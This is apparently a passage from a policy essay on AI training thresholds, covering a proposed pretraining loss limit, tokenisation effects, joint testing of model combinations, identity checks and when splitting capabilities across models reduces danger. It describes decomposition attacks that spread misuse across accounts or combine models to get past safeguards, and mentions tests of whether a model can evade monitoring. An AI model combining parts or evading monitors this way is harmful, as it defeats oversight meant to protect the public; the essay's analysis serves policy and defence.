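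If the limit restricts only pretraining, developers also have a reason to move effort into reinforcement learning. This would split the work by training stage instead of by model, and Kaplan thinks it may be more dangerous. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also argues that a company could very easily make its loss figure worse without making the model weaker. Anthropic also replied that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

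Comparing loss per token across companies is also difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000, the first model's loss per token is 23% lower. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

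Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. The limit doesn't cover later training, which they see as a reason to add further limits, and they note that Pachocki had raised this problem himself. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better methods without using them, so capability could jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. A cap on research compute has a similar weakness, because a company could quickly move the compute back to research.

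Neither side in this debate deals with groups of models. Averaging the predictions of two models can produce a lower loss than either alone, so each could stay within a loss limit that the pair would break. Kaplan instead proposes three other measures. Two of them, a capability score after all training and a test of whether a model can evade monitoring, would normally rate one model at a time. Only the third, how much AI speeds up AI research, would naturally cover a company's models together.

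### Outside models, small firms and unknown users

Joint assessment is manageable when a developer combines its own models, but users can also combine them with other developers' models. If a developer had one model in a market with 100 others, it would have 100 pairs to test and 4,950 groups of three, and the next release would change the list. A more realistic test would pair the model with a small reference set, such as the strongest downloadable model, the strongest model sold to the public, and a specialist model for each danger. Testers would still miss combinations with models outside the set or released later.

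A reference set also leaves open who is responsible. If a new model is dangerous only alongside an older one, the new model's developer may have to add safeguards while the older model's developer does nothing, even if only the latter can fix the problem cheaply. Some organisation with authority over both would have to decide which should act. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that it would stifle development.

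The cost of joint testing falls more heavily on small firms. A $1 million test is 0.1% of a $1 billion research budget but 10% of a $10 million one. If small firms are exempt, as they would be under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending limit, a small firm's specialist model could again supply what a large firm's model lacks. A public body could keep small firms in joint testing by running the tests itself and charging them little or nothing, but it would need access to competitors' models.

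Full counting also requires knowing who is acting. Company registers and spending records help identify developers, but users can open accounts under different names and at different companies. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a service can't reliably stop misuse split across accounts without also refusing many legitimate requests, unless it can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

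Stronger identity checks would make joint counting possible but reduce privacy. Companies would have to verify every customer and share records to count one person's activity across their services, and those records could include questions about health, legal trouble or politics. Companies could limit the loss of privacy by checking identity only for the most dangerous services. Organisations already have to apply for access to Claude Mythos, for example. Joint counting would then cover what people did on services where they had agreed to identify themselves, but not what they did elsewhere with an anonymous account.

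### Separation that reduces danger

Dividing capabilities can be a safety measure. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that AI could develop as many services, each with a bounded task, rather than one general agent with its own long-term goals. Together the services could do almost any kind of work, and people could use some of them to check others. Tomašev and colleagues see a danger in a similar arrangement, because a group of agents could become generally capable without anyone assessing the group.

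The same disagreement applies to dangerous knowledge. A developer could remove detailed virology from its general model and put it in a specialist model that only approved laboratories can use, which gives the pair of models in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. The pair may be much safer than one model with both abilities if hardly anyone can use the two together. If everyone can, the danger remains but the developer's tests no longer detect it.

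A threshold should ignore divisions that exist only on paper, such as a new subsidiary or product name, but give credit for divisions that make the parts hard to recombine. A rule with full division invariance would treat both kinds alike. The Seveso rule on chemicals does something similar to crediting real separation by counting distant sites separately.

How hard is hard enough depends on what the developer would otherwise have to do. Suppose an undivided model would cross a threshold, and its safeguards would then stop a share s of harmful attempts. If the developer divides the model, let q be the share of attempts in which someone manages to recombine the parts, and r the danger of the recombined parts compared with the original. If each part alone poses little danger, separation is safer when

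q × r < 1 − s.

A threshold resists splitting only if people succeed in recombining the parts less than 5% of the time, assuming safeguards stop 95% of attempts and the recombined parts are as dangerous as the original. If the recombined parts are only half as dangerous, the limit rises to 10%. Two models that anyone can use would often exceed these limits. For example, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded about 43% of the time when Jones and colleagues tested them.

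A developer can also keep the safeguards on every part. Separation then adds another barrier and needs no special permission, so the test matters only when the developer wants lighter duties in return for the separation.

The value of q depends most on access to the parts, since parts whose weights are public are easy to bring together and nobody can withdraw them later. It also depends on what has to pass between the parts. Users can copy text from one model to another in seconds, but a task that needs thousands of rapid exchanges is harder to divide between a public service and a supervised laboratory. A developer can nearly always recombine its own models, as can employees or AI agents with access to them, so separating products for customers does little to reduce dangers inside the company.

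A developer that wants lighter duties benefits from underestimating q, so an outside tester should measure it, using the access that a determined user could realistically get. Until then, the assessor should count the parts together. The measurement should also expire, because better agents and new outside models can make recombination easier even if the developer changes nothing.
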